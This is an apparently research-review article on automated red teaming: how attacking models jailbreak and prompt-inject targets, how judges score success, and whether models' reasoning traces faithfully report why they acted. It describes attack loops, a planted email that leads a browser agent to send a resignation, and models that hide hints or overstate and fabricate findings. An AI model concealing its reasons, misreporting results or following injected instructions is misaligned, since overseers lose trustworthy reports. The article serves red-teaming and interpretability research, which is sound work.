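# What an attacking AI model's reasoning traces reveal about the weaknesses it finds

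## What an attacking model writes down and what it could explain

In automated red teaming, one AI system tests another by attacking it. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines red teaming in general as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often by adversarial means. People have long done this by hand, but language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of it. They also produce a great deal of text as they work, including plans, guesses about the other system's weak points, failed attempts and comments on what went wrong. This text is valuable if it contains the real reason an attack worked, because a developer who knows the reason can repair the fault, while one who has only the attack may block just that attack and its near copies. It is hard to tell from reading the text whether a stated reason is the real one, since a model can write a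 fluent and sensible explanation that had nothing to do with why the attack worked.

### The attack loop

In a test of this kind, the attacker is the language model that writes or searches for attacks. The target is the model or agent under attack. An agent is a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line. The judge is the program or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. NIST notes that running the test requires only the ability to send queries to each model, and that no person has to refine the attempts.

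Many of the attacks are jailbreaks, inputs with which a user gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in text that the model will read, to override the instructions of its user or developer. This is possible because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example from Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. A user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While going through the inbox, the agent reads a planted email, follows its instructions, and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive.

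*Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the loop for attacks on commercial coding agents. The attacker receives a description of the target's task and the harmful outcome it must cause. It writes an attack, which the test software delivers as messages from the user or as altered text in a file, webpage or tool result. The target works until it finishes or uses up its budget. The judge then examines the messages, the actions and the final state of the system, and returns a 1 or a 0. The attacker uses that verdict, and whatever else it can observe, in its next attempt. OpenAI's attacker for Atlas runs a similar loop while it is still reasoning. It sends a draft attack to a simulator, receives a record of how the target would behave, and revises the draft, repeating this several times before it commits to a final attack.

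The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the judge counts the attack as successful. If the attacker has one try at each of 50 cases and the judge counts 20 as successful, the rate is 40%. The rate depends heavily on the number of tries. An attack that works one time in ten scores about 10% on single tries, but if the tester allows ten tries and one success is enough, the expected rate is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison in which one method scored 89% with 392 replies per request and its rival scored 31% with one. They also took requests from an existing jailbreak study and sent each one to the Llama 2 7B chat model 50 times, with no attack added, at a setting that makes replies more random. The judge counted at least one reply as a success for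 83% of the requests. So an attacker that succeeds on its fortieth try may write down a reason why that wording worked, when the same wording would fail on most repeats.

The judge makes errors too. If a share α of attacks truly succeeds, and the judge recognises a share t of the successes and wrongly accepts a share f of the failures, the expected measured success rate is tα + f(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on each of two targets succeed exactly half the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the replies from each. The expected measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successes on one target and accepts more failures on the other.

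Real judges differ by more than this. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight judges on the same 520 replies from the model Llama 3 8B and got attack success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%, compared with 5.0% from one human reader's labels. The highest rate came from a moderation filter. It flagged 34 replies that the human did not count as successes, and 32 of those were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. If an attacker explained why the target gave way in those 32 cases, it would be explaining something that did not happen.

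Adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them, can make the model more resistant without anyone learning why the attacks worked. OpenAI trained its browser agent against the automated attacker, concentrating on the attacks that still worked, and shipped the new version to all Atlas users. It also searched the attack records for faults outside the model, in the monitoring, the safety instructions given to the agent, and the surrounding system. To fix those faults, however, someone has to work out what happened in the attacks.

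### The records and who can read them

A single attempt can leave six records, and few people get to read them all.

| Record | What it contains | Who can usually read it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's reasoning trace | The text the attacker writes while working towards an attack | The attacker's developer, or anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights; other testers get a summary or nothing |
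| Attacker's tool trace | The attacker's tool calls and their results | The tester whose software runs the tools |
| The attack | The final messages or planted text | The tester and the judge |
| Target's reply and actions | What the target wrote and did | The tester and the judge, and usually the attacker |
| Target's reasoning trace | The text the target writes before it replies or acts | The target's developer, and the attacker if the developer allows it |
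| Judge's verdict | Success or failure, sometimes with a score or comment | The tester, and the attacker while it is still searching |

The reasoning traces, also called chains of thought, look the most useful but are the hardest to get. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw text of its Claude models' reasoning. Customers can request a summary written by a different model, and on newer Claude models the field is empty unless they do. OpenAI's equivalent guide, *Reasoning models*, also describes withholding the raw text and providing a summary on request, and Google offers only what it calls thought summaries. A tester who uses one of these companies' models as the attacker can therefore read, at best, a second model's summary of the attacker's reasoning and cannot check it against the original.

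The original reasoning traces may also be getting less complete. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported in September 2026 that a technique which improved OpenAI's Astra model also makes it reveal less of its thinking.

How much an attacker can see of the target varies just as much. OpenAI's internal attacker reads the target's full reasoning along with its actions. Outsiders cannot do this, and OpenAI counts it as an advantage over real adversaries. The attacker that Mao and colleagues built sees the task, the public tool interface and any exposed files, but not the target's private instructions or safety logic, and only the judge has the answer keys. An attacker that can read the target's reasoning can point to the step where things went wrong, while one that sees only replies and actions has to infer it.

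When the attacker's reasoning isn't available, some tests require it to state its reasons as part of the task, as some early attackers also had to. Mao and colleagues ran their attacker on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, whose raw reasoning customers cannot obtain. Their system stores a hypothesis that the attacker writes before each attack. Anyone can read these hypotheses in full, but they may not match the reasoning that came before them.

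### Reasons for the attack and reasons for the weakness

These records contain two kinds of claim, often in the same sentence. One is a rationale, a claim about why the attacker produced its output, such as "I wrote this because the last reply mentioned a manager." A rationale is faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the output. The other is an explanation of the target's weakness, such as "The target will give way because it does not check who is speaking." This is a claim about another system, so it is judged by whether it is true.

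Both an attacking model's written reasoning and the explanations it could give are hard to verify. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility. An explanation may persuade a human reader and still fail to reflect the computation that produced the output. Since nobody can observe that computation directly, researchers measure faithfulness indirectly, and the results vary with the task and the model.

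In an invented example, a pub runs its weekly quiz through a chatbot, which has been told the answer to a bonus question, "heron", and instructed to keep it secret until Friday. An attacking model has to get the word early. After several failures, it poses as the quiz's organiser and mentions in passing that today is Friday, and the chatbot reveals the word. The attacker writes in its record that it posed as this person because an earlier reply had mentioned the organiser, and that the chatbot revealed the word because it does not check whether someone claiming to be the organiser really is. Both explanations are plausible, but the idea of posing might have come from an example in the attacker's own instructions, and the mention of Friday might have been what made the chatbot reveal the word.

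| | The unchecked claim to be the organiser released the word | The mention of Friday released the word |
|---|---|---|
| **The earlier reply did prompt the pose** | Faithful and true. An identity check stops the leak, and the record shows how the attacker found it. | Faithful and false. The attacker reports its own route correctly, but after an identity check the word still leaks to anyone who mentions Friday. |
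| **An example in the attacker's instructions prompted the pose** | Unfaithful and true. An identity check stops the leak, although the attacker's account of its own route is wrong. | Unfaithful and false. The identity check fails, and the record misleads about the attacker as well. |

Only the column matters to the pub, because it shows whether the attacker's explanation of the chatbot is right. The row shows whether the attacker reported its own reasons faithfully, which matters to someone who studies the attacker or wants to know how far to rely on its notes in future. The top right cell, faithful but wrong, is the most likely to mislead, because a tester who is convinced that the attacker reports its reasons faithfully may also believe what it reports about the chatbot. For example, the attacker may write that it posed as the organiser because it expected the chatbot to believe organisers.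 This report is faithful if that expectation did produce the message, but the expectation can still be wrong.

There is also evidence that models explain themselves better than they explain each other. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations that other models wrote for the same answers. The self-explanations better helped an observer predict what the models would do next, even when the other model was stronger. An attacking model would lack this advantage when explaining its target's behaviour, which is what a developer needs explained. A faithful rationale still has a more modest use, because the tester can look up any evidence it cites, such as the earlier reply about the organiser.

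### Prediction, removal and repair

An explanation of a weakness can be tested only if some result would count against it. Mao and colleagues therefore store an enabling condition and a falsifier with each explanation. The enabling condition is the circumstance without which the attack would fail, and the falsifier is an observation, specified in advance, that would prove the explanation wrong. In one of their examples, an agent carries out a privileged action for someone who merely claims ownership. The enabling condition is that nothing independently authorises the action, and the falsifier is that the agent is seen verifying ownership. A stored attack is hard to learn from without these notes. If it fails on the next version of the target, the weakness may be gone, or the old attack may just be a poor fit for the new situation.

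A correct explanation should help someone *predict* what happens in cases that the attacker has not tried. Mayne and colleagues devised a measure of this for models' explanations of themselves, and the same arithmetic can serve for explanations of a target. An observer predicts the outcomes of new cases without the explanation and then with it, and the score is the gain in accuracy as a share of the largest gain possible:

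score = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer of the quiz chatbot correctly predicts the outcome of 60 of 100 new attempts without the attacker's explanation and 80 with it, the score is 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5. A score of zero would mean that the explanation didn't help, and a negative score would mean that it misled the observer. The score depends heavily on the choice of cases. If every message that poses as the organiser also mentions Friday, the observer will predict as well with the false explanation as with the true one. Researchers can also give the explanation back to the attacker to use on new cases. Mao and colleagues then allow one attack per case, with no retries or feedback, because a long enough search could succeed even with a useless explanation.

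*Removal* tests the cause more directly. The tester takes away what the explanation names, leaves the rest alone, and sees whether the attack still works. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes the procedure for reasoning traces. If a certain step is supposed to have determined the answer, deleting it should lower the model's confidence in that answer, and supplying only that step should roughly restore it. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) lists two similar measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. For the quiz, the tester would drop the claim to be the organiser and keep the mention of Friday, then do the reverse.

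The results can be misleading. If two causes are each enough alone, removing either one changes nothing, although both are real. Rewording a message to remove one element also tends to change its length and tone. If an attack works one time in ten, a single failure after the removal is almost no evidence that the element mattered, because the original would also have failed nine times in ten. The tester has to run both versions many times and compare their success rates.

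*Repair* changes the target instead. The developer removes the enabling condition, for instance by adding an authorisation check before privileged actions, as Mao and colleagues did, and then reruns the old attacks along with new ones aimed at the same weakness. Developers want a successful repair most, but it can succeed for reasons unrelated to the explanation. A target that refuses everything will pass, so the developer has to rerun ordinary tasks too. A general filter might have stopped the same attacks, which is why Mao and colleagues compared their repairs with general defences on the same cases. Adversarial training on the attack might also have stopped them. If the pub forbade its chatbot to discuss birds, the word would stay secret until Friday, but this wouldn't show whether the organiser or the date had caused the leak.

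## Whether models report their own reasons

It is hard to check whether an attacker's rationale is faithful, because nobody knows in advance what produced the attack. Researchers instead test models on exam questions and puzzles, where they can plant a reason for giving a particular answer. They see whether the planted reason changes the answer and whether it appears in the reasoning trace. They also alter the trace to see whether the answer depends on it.

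### The hint experiment

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a large version of this test on 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model first answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. It then answered them again with a hint that favoured a wrong option, for instance a line stating that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C. If a model had chosen A the first time and now chose C, Young concluded that the hint had changed the answer. A second language model, the rater, then read the reasoning and decided whether it acknowledged relying on the hint. The score counts only the changed answers:

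acknowledgement rate = changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all answers changed by the hint

If a hint changes 40 of 100 answers, and the reasoning acknowledges it in 10 of those 40 cases, the acknowledgment rate is 25%. The other 60 cases are excluded because a model need not report a hint that had no effect. Such cases can make up most of the data. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67% to 76% of cases, and many models failed to mention the cue in those cases too.

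When a model switches from a wrong answer to the right one after a correct hint, it may have solved the problem on its second attempt without relying on the hint. *CRoS* (2026) therefore uses only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, and then suggests a wrong answer. Its questions are open-ended because a model guessing among four options would sometimes pick the hinted one by chance.

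The design goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin, Michael and colleagues. According to Young, they steered models on difficult reasoning tasks by, for example, attributing an answer to an authority or putting the right answer in the same position in every worked example. As Lanham, Chen and colleagues summarise the result in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), the final answers followed the bias, while the reasoning gave a different explanation and did not mention the bias.

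In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test, with six kinds of hint, to models trained to reason at length before answering. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that had changed its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space doesn't seem to explain the omissions.

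Chen and colleagues also studied reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in a way its developer did not intend. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. When this training made models use the hints more, the models acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time. Rewarding correct answers raised acknowledgement modestly at first, but the gains levelled off.

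Young's own rates are mostly higher. The average was 69.7% over 10,276 changed answers, and rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's number of parameters (its adjustable values) did not predict the rate well. But Young also scored the same answers with a different method, which searched the reasoning for telltale words and passed unclear cases to a panel of three models. The two methods gave different results for which hints the models conceal.

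| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to the rater | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself gave this answer earlier | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

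The professor hint shows why the word search and the rater differed. The word search accepted any reasoning that mentioned the professor's belief, while the rater accepted only reasoning that relied on it to reach the answer. An attacker's notes present the same difficulty, because an idea can appear in them without affecting the attack.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reran the experiment of Chen and colleagues on 30 newer models in *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026). It could not reproduce the DeepSeek-R1 figures. Its rater, Claude Opus 4.8, found far more acknowledgement than Chen and colleagues had, but the older Claude 3 Opus came close to their number on the same transcripts. Nobody can say which rater is correct, because there is no known right answer to compare them with. The 25% and 39% therefore do not establish how often models conceal their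 reasons, although some concealment appears in every version of the test.

Anthropic had written in the reports that accompany its models that the test no longer worked because recent models hardly used the hints. Redwood found that recent models still use them. All 30 models also acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. The median gap fell to 19 points after Redwood removed questions that a model could get right by itself on another try.

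What testers learn also depends on whether they read the model's reasoning or only its final reply. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched both for signs of the hint in 10,506 changed answers. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint and the reply left it out, while the reverse happened in 0.5%. A word search only approximates acknowledgement, but the imbalance is large. Testers who use a commercial model as the attacker usually cannot get its full reasoning, and even Redwood had to rely on summaries for the newest closed models.

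### Leaving something out and getting it wrong

A trace that omits the hint may still be accurate in what it includes. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint experiment confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model's computation involves a very large number of operations, and any short verbal account must leave most of them out. In their own hint experiments on three small models, at least 80% of the traces failed the test. In one further test on the failed traces, they replaced the whole trace with three dots, and in many settings this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases. The reasoning in those cases had affected the answer even though it never mentioned the hint.

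They also sampled each model's reasoning repeatedly. If a model omits the hint because it selects what to report, some other run should mention it. With 16 samples, the chance that at least one acknowledged the professor hint rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. More samples made little difference for hints placed in metadata or in visual marks.

This supports their argument only in part. A model that acknowledges a hint in one run out of eight has a 1 − (7/8)¹⁶, or about 88%, chance of doing so at least once in 16 runs. The model evidently can report the hint, but a tester with a single trace would still miss it seven times out of eight. Their causal analysis is harder to dismiss. They found that a hint can change the written reasoning without being mentioned in it, and that the changed reasoning then helps change the answer. Such a trace shows part of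 the reasoning behind the answer but omits the hint that influenced it.

### Changing the reasoning to see whether the answer follows

The hint experiment changes the question, but Lanham and colleagues changed the model's reasoning. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, the model had probably already chosen it.

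In one question, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model had to find the share of the population with at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures in its reasoning to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% inside the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead. The answer clearly depended on the written steps. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time across all the algebra problems of this type, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

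The study also tested two ways the reasoning text might improve accuracy without being a real explanation. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit. Rewording the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, which is evidence against a code hidden in the choice of words. These results are for a 2023 model that was not trained to produce long reasoning.

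Reasoning changed the 175-billion-parameter model's answer less often than a 13-billion-parameter model's on seven of the eight sets. If larger models rely less on what they write, the traces of the strongest attackers would be the least useful. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives some support for this lower reliance, as larger models depended less on the final part of the trace and were less affected by changes to it. But they also responded more to changes in earlier steps, so they did not rely less on every part of the trace.

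*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) found the opposite on a puzzle with a known correct state after every step. Four boxes hold the letters A, B, C and D, and the model tracks them through a series of swaps, writing out the order each time. Suppose the first swap gives B, A, C, D, and the researcher changes this in the model's text to C, A, B, D. If the next instruction is to swap the last two boxes, a model that relies on its text will write C, A, D, B, while one that has kept track internally will write B, A, D, C.

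The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the altered step 16% to 18% of the time, and the largest, with 14 billion, did so 97% to 100% of the time. Part of the increase is due to skill, since a model that cannot do the puzzle cannot carry an altered step forward either. But when Xin counted only problems that a model had solved correctly up to the change, reliance still rose with size among the models able to do the task.

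The two results are compatible if a model's need to write out its reasoning depends on how hard the task is for it. In Xin's test, every capable model did no better than chance (1 in 24) when asked for the answer alone once there were four or more swaps, so these models had to write the steps down. With only two swaps, the larger models could often answer without written steps, and accuracy among the trained Qwen3 models rose with size from 9% to 58%. School science questions were similarly easy for the model that Lanham and colleagues used. However, Xin tested only one puzzle, and no model above 14 billion parameters or in a long reasoning mode. A current frontier model may be able to do internally much of what these models had to write out.

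Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked inside models with a tool that breaks internal activity into separate features, each roughly corresponding to a concept. They identified the features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it reasoned first, then removed them and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Within a family of models, the effects were stronger overall in the larger ones. But some features that affected the answer corresponded to nothing in the written reasoning. Overlap in features also poorly predicted their effect on the answer, so finding the same concepts in both places does not show that they influenced it.

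All these measurements depend on which cases the researchers keep. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, changed an intermediate value in arithmetic problems and checked whether the model's answer changed as it should. For the model GLM-5.3, it did so in 50.7% of 1,000 problems. Among the problems that the model had originally answered correctly, the figure was 58.1%. Dropping the wrong answers therefore raised measured faithfulness by 7.4 points, although the model was the same. Their formula for the gap is

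gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

where A is 1 if the answer changes as it should and C is 1 if the original answer was correct. The covariance measures how far the two go together. GLM-5.3 answered 51.5% of the original problems correctly and met both conditions in 29.9%, so the gap is (0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515) / 0.515, or about 0.074. Some of it arises because the correctly answered problems were easier, with fewer operations. The gap was positive for all four models that made errors, but statistically clear for only two of them. A tester who reads the reasoning only of successful attacks also makes a selection, and it could distort the estimate in the same way.

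### When incomplete reasoning is still informative

If a model can't do a task without writing out its reasoning, its trace has to contain something about how it did the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B mathematics questions that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. A correct answer therefore meant the model had used the clue. The clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to puzzles that took several steps to work out. METR also asked the models to solve the clues without written reasoning, to learn which clues required it.

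METR applied a strict standard, which requires the reasoning to acknowledge the clue, and a relaxed one, which requires only that it show every major step from the clue to the answer. In METR's illustration, the clue is the expression 7 + 8 × 2. A model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 to 16 and answers 23. The trace fails the strict standard because it falsely attributes the idea to a dream, but it passes the relaxed one because it shows the steps of the calculation.

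The models often failed the strict standard, even on complex clues. But in 21,272 runs with clues that they could not use without written reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard. METR then asked OpenAI's model o3 to judge whether a run had used a clue, showing it the reasoning and the answer but not the clue. o3 detected 99.3% of the runs that had used one, and about 99% even when the clue was easy enough to use without written reasoning.

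The detector also wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs that had no clue. If clue use were rare, say 100 of 10,000 runs, the detector would catch about 99 of those runs and wrongly flag about 376 others, so only about one flag in five would be correct. METR's instructions also pushed the models to use the clues, which may have made them write about the clues more than usual. METR tried to counter this by having people write prompts meant to make the models hide their reasoning, and reports that its results held up against modest efforts of this kind.

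METR showed that a trace can reveal whether a model used a clue, even if the model gives a false reason for using it. That is enough for a developer who wants to catch bad behaviour. A tester who wants to learn why an attacking model chose a certain approach needs more than that, and would do better to rely on the worked steps in the trace than on the model's comments about where its ideas came from.

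### What carries over to an attacker

A tester could try the hint experiment on the attacker from the pub quiz by running it many times with the example of posing as someone in its instructions and many times without. If the attacker posed as the organiser mostly when it had the example, the tester could count how often it credited the example in its notes and how often it credited the chatbot's earlier reply. This would show whether the rationale was faithful, but not what made the chatbot reveal the word. Altering the attacker's reasoning can likewise show that a belief about the chatbot shaped the attack, but not that the belief is true.

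The difficulty of the attack probably matters too. An attacker may need to write its plan down if it has to combine the results of several tool calls over many steps, but not if it only has to write a single persuasive sentence. The findings of METR and Xin suggest that the trace of a multi-step attack like this would contain the main steps. Redwood's finding about correct hints suggests that, if attackers resemble models answering exam questions, they may be least likely to credit the tester's instructions when those instructions contained good advice.

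Training on success does not correct any of this by itself. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that the usual training methods score each output separately. In reinforcement learning, the model learns to maximise the average of a reward that depends only on the input and the output. For example, an attacker might get a reward of 1 when the judge counts its attack as successful and 0 otherwise. Two runs that end in the same successful message then get the same reward, even if one gives the true reason for the message and the other invents one. Accurate reasoning may still become more common if it helps the attacker find attacks, but the training does not reward accuracy itself.

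Pres and colleagues propose scoring several outputs together, so that a model is rewarded when its description of itself matches its behaviour across a set of cases. This would reward an attacking model for reporting its own reasons faithfully. To reward it for explaining the target's weakness correctly, the tester would have to compare its claims with the target's behaviour instead.

Claims about a target can be wrong in simpler ways. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic identified as Chinese and state-sponsored used Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations, with a handful of confirmed intrusions. Claude carried out most of the work, but it "frequently overstated findings" and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and presented publicly available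 information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check every claimed result. They could check a password by trying it, but checking an explanation of why an attack worked takes repeated experiments.

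## Whether written reasoning makes an attacker better

An attacker's reasoning can be useful even if it is inaccurate. Testers can measure how much it helps with an ablation, in which they remove one part of a system, here the written reasoning, and compare success rates with and without it. Attacking models have written down reasons since 2023, but early studies focused more on other parts of the attacker.

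### Early attackers that gave reasons

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, built an attacker called PAIR. In each round, PAIR writes a new attack and an assessment of how it improves on earlier attempts. It can read those attempts, the target's replies and the judge's verdicts. PAIR's success rate on 100 harmful requests fell from 93% to 87% when the researchers removed the instruction to write the assessment, and to 76% when they instead removed the example attacks from its instructions.

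The six-point drop is weak evidence that the assessments helped. The same attacker scored 88% against the same target in another of the paper's experiments, so the rate varies by nearly six points from run to run. PAIR also had little to assess, because it held 30 separate conversations per request, each at most three rounds long, and succeeded most often in the first or second round.

Longer conversations made little difference. In *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran PAIR for 15 rounds against Llama 2 7B, and only two of its successes came after the third round. After a few refusals, PAIR's attacker tended to drift from the original request to avoid being refused again.

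*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) kept the written reasoning and added a search. Its attacker, TAP, writes several variations of a prompt at each step, and a second model discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target. Against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of requests, compared with 48% when it wrote only one variation per step. The main ablations varied the search but not the reasoning.

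GOAT, an attacker from Meta, holds conversations of up to five turns. Before each message, it writes an observation about the target's last reply, a thought about its own progress and a strategy. The target sees only the message. In *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2024) gave GOAT ten conversations per request, and it succeeded at least once on 97% of requests against Llama 3.1 8B. It also beat Crescendo, an earlier multi-turn attacker, on every target. However, GOAT had seven known techniques to choose from, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reasoning.

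Records of stated strategies are also easy to misread. In GOAT's successful conversations with Llama 3.1, the attacker usually opened with a hypothetical scenario. Pavlova and colleagues describe this as the opening it had the most success with, which is true as a count but doesn't show that the opening works better than others. If an attacker opens this way in 80 of 100 conversations, and all openings work equally well, about 80% of its successes will start this way too.

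*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a strategy as text that raises an attack's score when the attacker adds it. A summariser model, separate from the attacker, reads a lower-scoring and a higher-scoring attempt and describes what the better one did differently. The system stores the strategy's name, a short definition and the better attack as an example. When a target later replies much as it did to the weaker attempt, the system shows the attacker the strategies that went with the largest score gains in similar situations.

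Two attempts usually differ in several ways, and the summariser does not test which difference raised the score, so each stored strategy is a hypothesis about what worked. Liu and colleagues did show that the library is useful against other targets. Their attacker, using 21 strategies collected from attacks on Llama 2 7B, succeeded on 27.5% of requests against that model and 48.0% against Gemini Pro, which was an easier target for most attack methods. But every entry includes an example attack, so the attacker may have benefited from imitating the examples rather than from the explanations.

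### How SIRAJ revises a failed attack

*SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether reasoning helps an attacker. Its targets are agents that use tools such as email, calendars and bank accounts. Each test case contains a user's instruction, the material the agent will find while carrying it out, and a harmful outcome. The danger may come from the user or from the material. GPT-5 writes the first version of each case, in which the harmful purpose is often so explicit that the agent refuses.

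The attacker then has three attempts to revise the test case. Before each attempt, it reads the record of the agent's earlier rounds, including the agent's tool calls and replies. It picks techniques from a list, most of them forms of persuasion, and rewrites the instruction or the material. It must keep the same harmful outcome and intent. The main success rate counts only test cases whose first version the agent refused. GPT-4.1 is the judge, and its verdicts matched human labels in 94 of 100 cases.

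Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, can run with its reasoning on or off. Turning it on raised the success rate from 20.7% to 25.9% against agents built on GPT-5-mini, from 17.6% to 25.5% against GPT-5, and from 23.3% to 36.8% against o4-mini. These rates cover only the test cases whose first version the agent refused, which is a modest number. With reasoning on, 62.9% of all 384 test cases eventually succeeded against GPT-5-mini, including those that worked in their first version, so the agent must have refused (1 − 0.629) / (1 − 0.259), or about half, of the first versions. The 5.2-point gain against GPT-5-mini is therefore about ten test cases. That could be chance, but gains against all three models are harder to dismiss as chance.

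The attacker also did better when it had more information about its failures. Zhou and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, three attempts per test case under different conditions.

| What the attacker could read about earlier attempts | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.2% | 45.7% | 37.6% |
| The attempts, and the fact that they failed | 37.8% | 47.3% | 49.6% |
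| The attempts, and what the agent did and replied | 45.6% | 52.2% | 55.8% |

The attacker scored five to eight points higher when it could read the agent's actions and replies than when it was told only that it had failed. It evidently used this information about the target, but it may have done so without a correct diagnosis, for example by finding the sentence the agent objected to and rewording it.

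### Training on a summary of the reasoning

DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was long and repetitive. In one published trace, it goes back and forth over whether its instructions allow it to reword a fee policy. Zhou and colleagues therefore told it to reason under four headings: what the test case is, why earlier attempts failed, which techniques to use now, and how to apply them. This raised its average success rate from 45.2% to 50.7% across five settings (three target models, and two of them again with extra safety instructions).

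The researchers then used distillation, in which a small model learns from a large model's output. They collected DeepSeek-R1's successful attacks on GPT-5-mini and trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 1,950 of them. They repeated this with different kinds of reasoning attached to the attacks. The averages below cover the same five settings.

| What Qwen3-8B learned from | Average success rate |
|---|---|
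| No extra training | 25.4% |
| Attacks alone | 36.4% |
| Attacks with DeepSeek-R1's ordinary reasoning | 37.9% |
| Attacks with its ordinary reasoning, condensed by GPT-5 | 40.7% |
| Attacks with its full reasoning under the four headings | 46.1% |
| Attacks with its own summary under the four headings | 48.1% |
| The same summaries, then reinforcement learning | 51.2% |

The final model, SIRAJ, succeeded about twice as often as the untrained Qwen3-8B. It beat DeepSeek-R1 when DeepSeek-R1 reasoned in its ordinary way, and roughly matched it when DeepSeek-R1 used the headings. SIRAJ also wrote far less, producing about 3,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) per test case against GPT-5-mini, compared with DeepSeek-R1's 9,900.

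The effect of shortening is clearest in the two versions that used the headings. When DeepSeek-R1 reasons under them, it writes a long trace and then a summary before it gives the attack. Training on the summary worked slightly better on average than training on the long trace, although the long trace was slightly ahead in two of the five settings, so the small model did not need most of the text. Some reasoning still helped, because training on the attacks alone gave a rate 11.7 points lower than training with the summaries, which did better in all five settings.

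The experiment shows that a student model can do without the long reasoning once its teacher has found the attack, but the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, may still have needed that reasoning to find it. The experiment also does not show which sentences in a summary are useful. To learn that, the researchers would have to edit individual steps, as Lanham and colleagues did with reasoning about exam questions.

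Zhou and colleagues emphasise the 10.2-point gap between training on ordinary reasoning and training on the summaries. Length explains only part of this gap, because the gain was only 2.8 points when GPT-5 condensed the ordinary reasoning. The summaries also came with different and probably better attacks, since DeepSeek-R1 attacked more effectively when it used the headings. The small model also learned a lot from the attacks themselves, since imitating them without any reasoning raised its rate by 11 points.

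The reinforcement learning that followed rewarded the attacker for succeeding, staying close to the original test case, and using the required format and headings. The attacker earned the heading reward by filling in the headings, whether or not it correctly explained an earlier failure.

### Reasoning written for an existing attack

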